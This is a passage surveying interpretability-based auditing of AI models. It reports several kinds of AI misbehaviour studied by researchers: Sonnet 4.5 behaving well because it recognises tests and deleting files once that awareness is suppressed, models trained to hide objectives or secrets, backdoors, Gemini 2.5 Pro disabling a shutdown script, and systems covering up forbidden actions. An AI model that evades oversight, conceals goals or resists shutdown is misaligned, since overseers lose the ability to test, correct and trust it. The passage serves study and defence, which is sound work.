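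However, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in more than 80% of the scenarios that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers call recognising a test evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, its score may not predict how it behaves with real users. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

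A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so testers can't rule out awareness by discarding every reply that mentions a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a search for such unspoken awareness. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared how strongly its features activated in an early version of the model and in the final one. On the honeypots, the largest increase was in a feature that responds to fake or suspicious content. Features for machine-generated text, fiction and discussions of AI safety also activated more strongly on some of the tests. The researchers measured the honeypot activations on the prompts alone, so these features were not just responding to the model's own remarks.

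A second method needed only the models' outputs. The researchers took the scores that the model gives to candidate tokens and exaggerated how they had changed since an earlier model:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose the old model scores "test" at 1 and "task" at 3, while the new one scores them at 2 and 3. With only these two options, the old model produces "test" 12% of the time and the new one 27%. Amplification with α = 1 raises the new model's score for "test" to 3 and its probability to 50%. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made remarks about tests more common. In one scenario, the amplified model's output identified a test that Sonnet 4.5's output had not mentioned. Some of the evidence for unspoken awareness therefore came from behaviour, although collecting it required access to both models' full scores.

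The researchers then chose 14 patterns of activation that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were features from the sparse autoencoder, and the other four were differences in activation between pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted one pattern at a time, at every token, while the model worked through the honeypots.

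Every subtraction made the model mention tests less often. Most either didn't make it misbehave or did so in 1% to 5% of the scenarios, and the highest rates were 8% to 9%. In the scenario with the compliance scan, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the files and said nothing about a test. After the researchers subtracted a pattern for testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

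### What the subtraction shows

Any large enough disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also subtracted ten random features, scaled to the same size as the chosen ones. Subtracting the random features reduced mentions of tests less and never led to a misaligned action. The comparison is weaker for the four patterns from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not match their sizes to the random features. The smallest effects are weak evidence, since a model that passes 100 tests could still have a failure rate of up to 3%.

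The effect varied between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned a test and never misbehaved. It took misaligned actions in one or a few of the 50 after the subtraction, whereas Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. On scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, with or without the subtraction.

As with the parasite features, a pattern can change behaviour under intervention and still matter little when the model runs normally. Anthropic checked this on 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model. Among those that did not mention a test, the activations of four features distinguished misaligned replies from aligned ones only slightly better than chance.

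The patterns may also represent something besides evaluation awareness. If a pattern also represented ethical restraint, subtracting it would remove some of both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't refer to good or bad conduct and the features don't seem to represent it. But the feature for fake or suspicious content also makes the model more likely to output "fraud", so subtracting that feature might make the model less alert to wrongdoing as well as to tests.

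*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, makes a stronger claim about the episode. It says Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the tests, and concludes that they had measured evaluation awareness instead of alignment. Anthropic's results support a weaker conclusion. Even with the most effective subtraction, Sonnet 4.5 behaved better on the honeypots than Sonnet 4. No feature for deception or secrecy stood out among those that had changed during training, and the altered model mostly went along with harmful instructions instead of pursuing goals of its own. Recognising a test may simply prompt the model to follow its principles.

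The 8% figure also doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use, because the scenarios were still invented and users can't subtract activations. A more direct approach would be to write scenarios that the model can't tell from real work. But DeepMind's team points out that the model can recognise text written by another model, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce them.

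The first clue in this investigation was behavioural, since the model's outputs kept mentioning tests. Researchers then used collective directions to estimate how much awareness of being tested mattered. They did not trace the mechanism by which recognising a test leads the model to refuse.

Later models show the same tendency. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than its predecessors. Its activations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour have been modest so far.

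*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, found with a tool that turns activations into sentences. The researchers trained two copies of a model together. One describes a list of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description. Training favours informative descriptions because leaving out important information makes the rebuilt activations less accurate. But training does not directly reward true descriptions, and it is easy to trust a fluent sentence too much, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

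### Finding secrets that researchers planted

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would behave in every real situation, so the findings of such investigations can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers can create a known answer by training a model to keep a secret and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked researchers who didn't know the objective to look for it. DeepMind's team thinks highly of this experiment but notes a weakness. The researchers looking for the objective received a collection of texts that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the task was to find those documents. A model with an accidental objective might have none.

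Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted three kinds of secret in language models. One model gave hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another followed instructions written in a simple code but would not reveal what they meant. A third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it when asked. A smaller model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess the secret from the evidence each method produced.

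The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another successful method was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The idea is that training had taught the assistant character to keep the secret, and this lesson might not apply when the model plays the user. This explanation relies on the concept of a persona, but an auditor can use the method without measuring anything inside the model.

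Cywiński and colleagues also reasoned that a model must represent a secret internally in order to use it. One of their methods looks for the secret among the features of a sparse autoencoder, ranked by

a × log(1/d),

where a is a feature's average activation on the prompt and d is how often the feature is active in general. With natural logarithms, a feature with an average activation of 2 that is active 1% of the time scores 9.2. One with an average of 6 that is active half the time scores only 4.2, because it probably represents something common. Another method, the logit lens, showed words associated with women in a middle layer while the model was denying that it knew the user's gender, at least in hand-picked examples.

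These internal methods consistently helped the auditor, but less than the best prompting methods did. The comparison was reasonably fair. Training on a narrow set of examples can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which would make internal methods look better than they are, so the researchers added at least ten times as many unrelated examples to the training data of two of the three models.

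### One investigator and thirteen sets of tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, either with sample conversations that displayed it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The stricter method used earlier confessions as examples of what not to say.

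The investigator was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each of the 56 models, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools. The table gives the overall success rates for some of the sets.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
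| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Plus raw text for the model to continue, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Plus user messages for the model to complete, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Plus the beginnings of replies, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Plus transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

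Without the helper model, the three prompting methods did no better than ordinary conversation. The gain came from trying many varied prompts at once.

Internal tools gave smaller gains, and only on some models. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model.

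The best prompting method also owed much of its success to how the researchers had planted the behaviours. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, presumably because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour produces similar text when it continues raw text. A model that developed a behaviour by accident might not produce such text. On models trained on conversations, the gains were much smaller, and the stricter training against confession largely removed them.

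Petri's transcripts helped the investigator find one behaviour but made it worse at finding another. With the transcripts, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 using conversation alone. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Petri's standard instructions concentrate on high-stakes sabotage, which can distract from behaviour visible in ordinary replies.

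These rates measure what one small model could do with each tool, which may be less than the tool can reveal. Some tools produced accurate clues when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone, but Haiku 4.5 used those tools too little, mistook noise for evidence or failed to turn the clues into a correct guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a better result for internal evidence on another auditing test, where agents that could read descriptions of activations did better than the baselines, even without access to the model's training data.

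### Comparing neurons before and after training

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training can look for what changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original. They tested this on models with emergent misalignment, models that had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, and models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. This is especially useful for backdoors, which ordinary tests can easily miss.

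Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The usual test is whether such a model now fails questions on the subject. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some apparently did so with something like a backdoor. This is the clearest case in these studies of internal evidence showing what a standard test misses. It is also closer to a mechanistic explanation than the steering of Sonnet 4.5, because the neurons helped to show how the training had lowered the scores.

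Neurons were less impressive as detectors of harmful text. Shone and Dunlap chose them without labelled examples. They generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that has examples of the harm it wants to block should therefore probably train a classifier. Neurons are more useful when nobody knows what the harm looks like, because there are then no examples to label.

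### When testing is enough

Internal methods are sometimes unnecessary. DeepMind's team wanted to know why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While the model was solving mathematics problems on a computer, a message warned that the computer would shut it down after its next request for a problem. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown.

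The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let the computer shut it down. When they added that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so a behavioural explanation was enough. That explanation may not hold for every model, because another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

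The Gemini investigation was quick because the model had written down its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to their thinking, partly because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, DeepMind's team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a measurable task to track progress on it. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations. It concluded it had learned far more from trying them on practical tasks, such as the comparison with linear probes.

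The team recommends trying simple methods first, including prompting and reading a model's reasoning. It also suggests a time limit for open-ended exploration, often about two weeks. The team no longer expects work on internals to be more rigorous than work on behaviour. Its main example of the new approach was the Sonnet 4.5 investigation. The team thinks this investigation also showed that sparse autoencoder features were no better for steering than patterns from pairs of prompts, which take far less work to obtain.

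The team takes seriously the objection that a measurable task can drift from its purpose. A lie detector that responds only when a model openly plans to lie could score perfectly on a test and still miss a model that lies more carefully. AuditBench gives a real example. During development, Sheshadri and colleagues judged their tools by whether the output contained clues to the hidden behaviour, which was much quicker than full investigations. Some tools did well on this measure but did not help the investigator.

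DeepMind's team advises researchers to keep asking how a task might differ from the real aim, and to replace the task when it does. Sheshadri and colleagues could find the difference because they also ran full investigations. This check is harder when the aim is to make future models safe, because nobody can test those models yet.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into readable parts. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at several levels of abstraction. The announcement came less than a month before 2027, the year by which Anthropic had hoped to detect most model problems reliably.

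Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Developers also have less written reasoning to rely on. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. The team therefore wants to monitor activations directly, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

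Some AI safety researchers object that strategies like DeepMind's abandon the deep understanding the problem requires. They argue that major discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody can predict how they will be used. Newton could not have predicted what people would do with mechanics, and might have chosen a lesser problem if he had insisted on results within ten years. Others reply that most progress comes in small steps, which can greatly reduce the risks from AI even if nobody ever understands intelligence from first principles.

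DeepMind's team accepts that it has, strictly speaking, given up on complete reverse-engineering. It also concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of this research to do. But the team argues that researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the field would benefit if more of them turned to practical problems.

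The audits partly support both sides. Shone and Dunlap relied on the Jacobian lens, which came from more basic research, and Anthropic's researchers needed a sparse autoencoder to notice that the feature for suspicious content had grown. But none of these audits required anything close to a complete account of a network.
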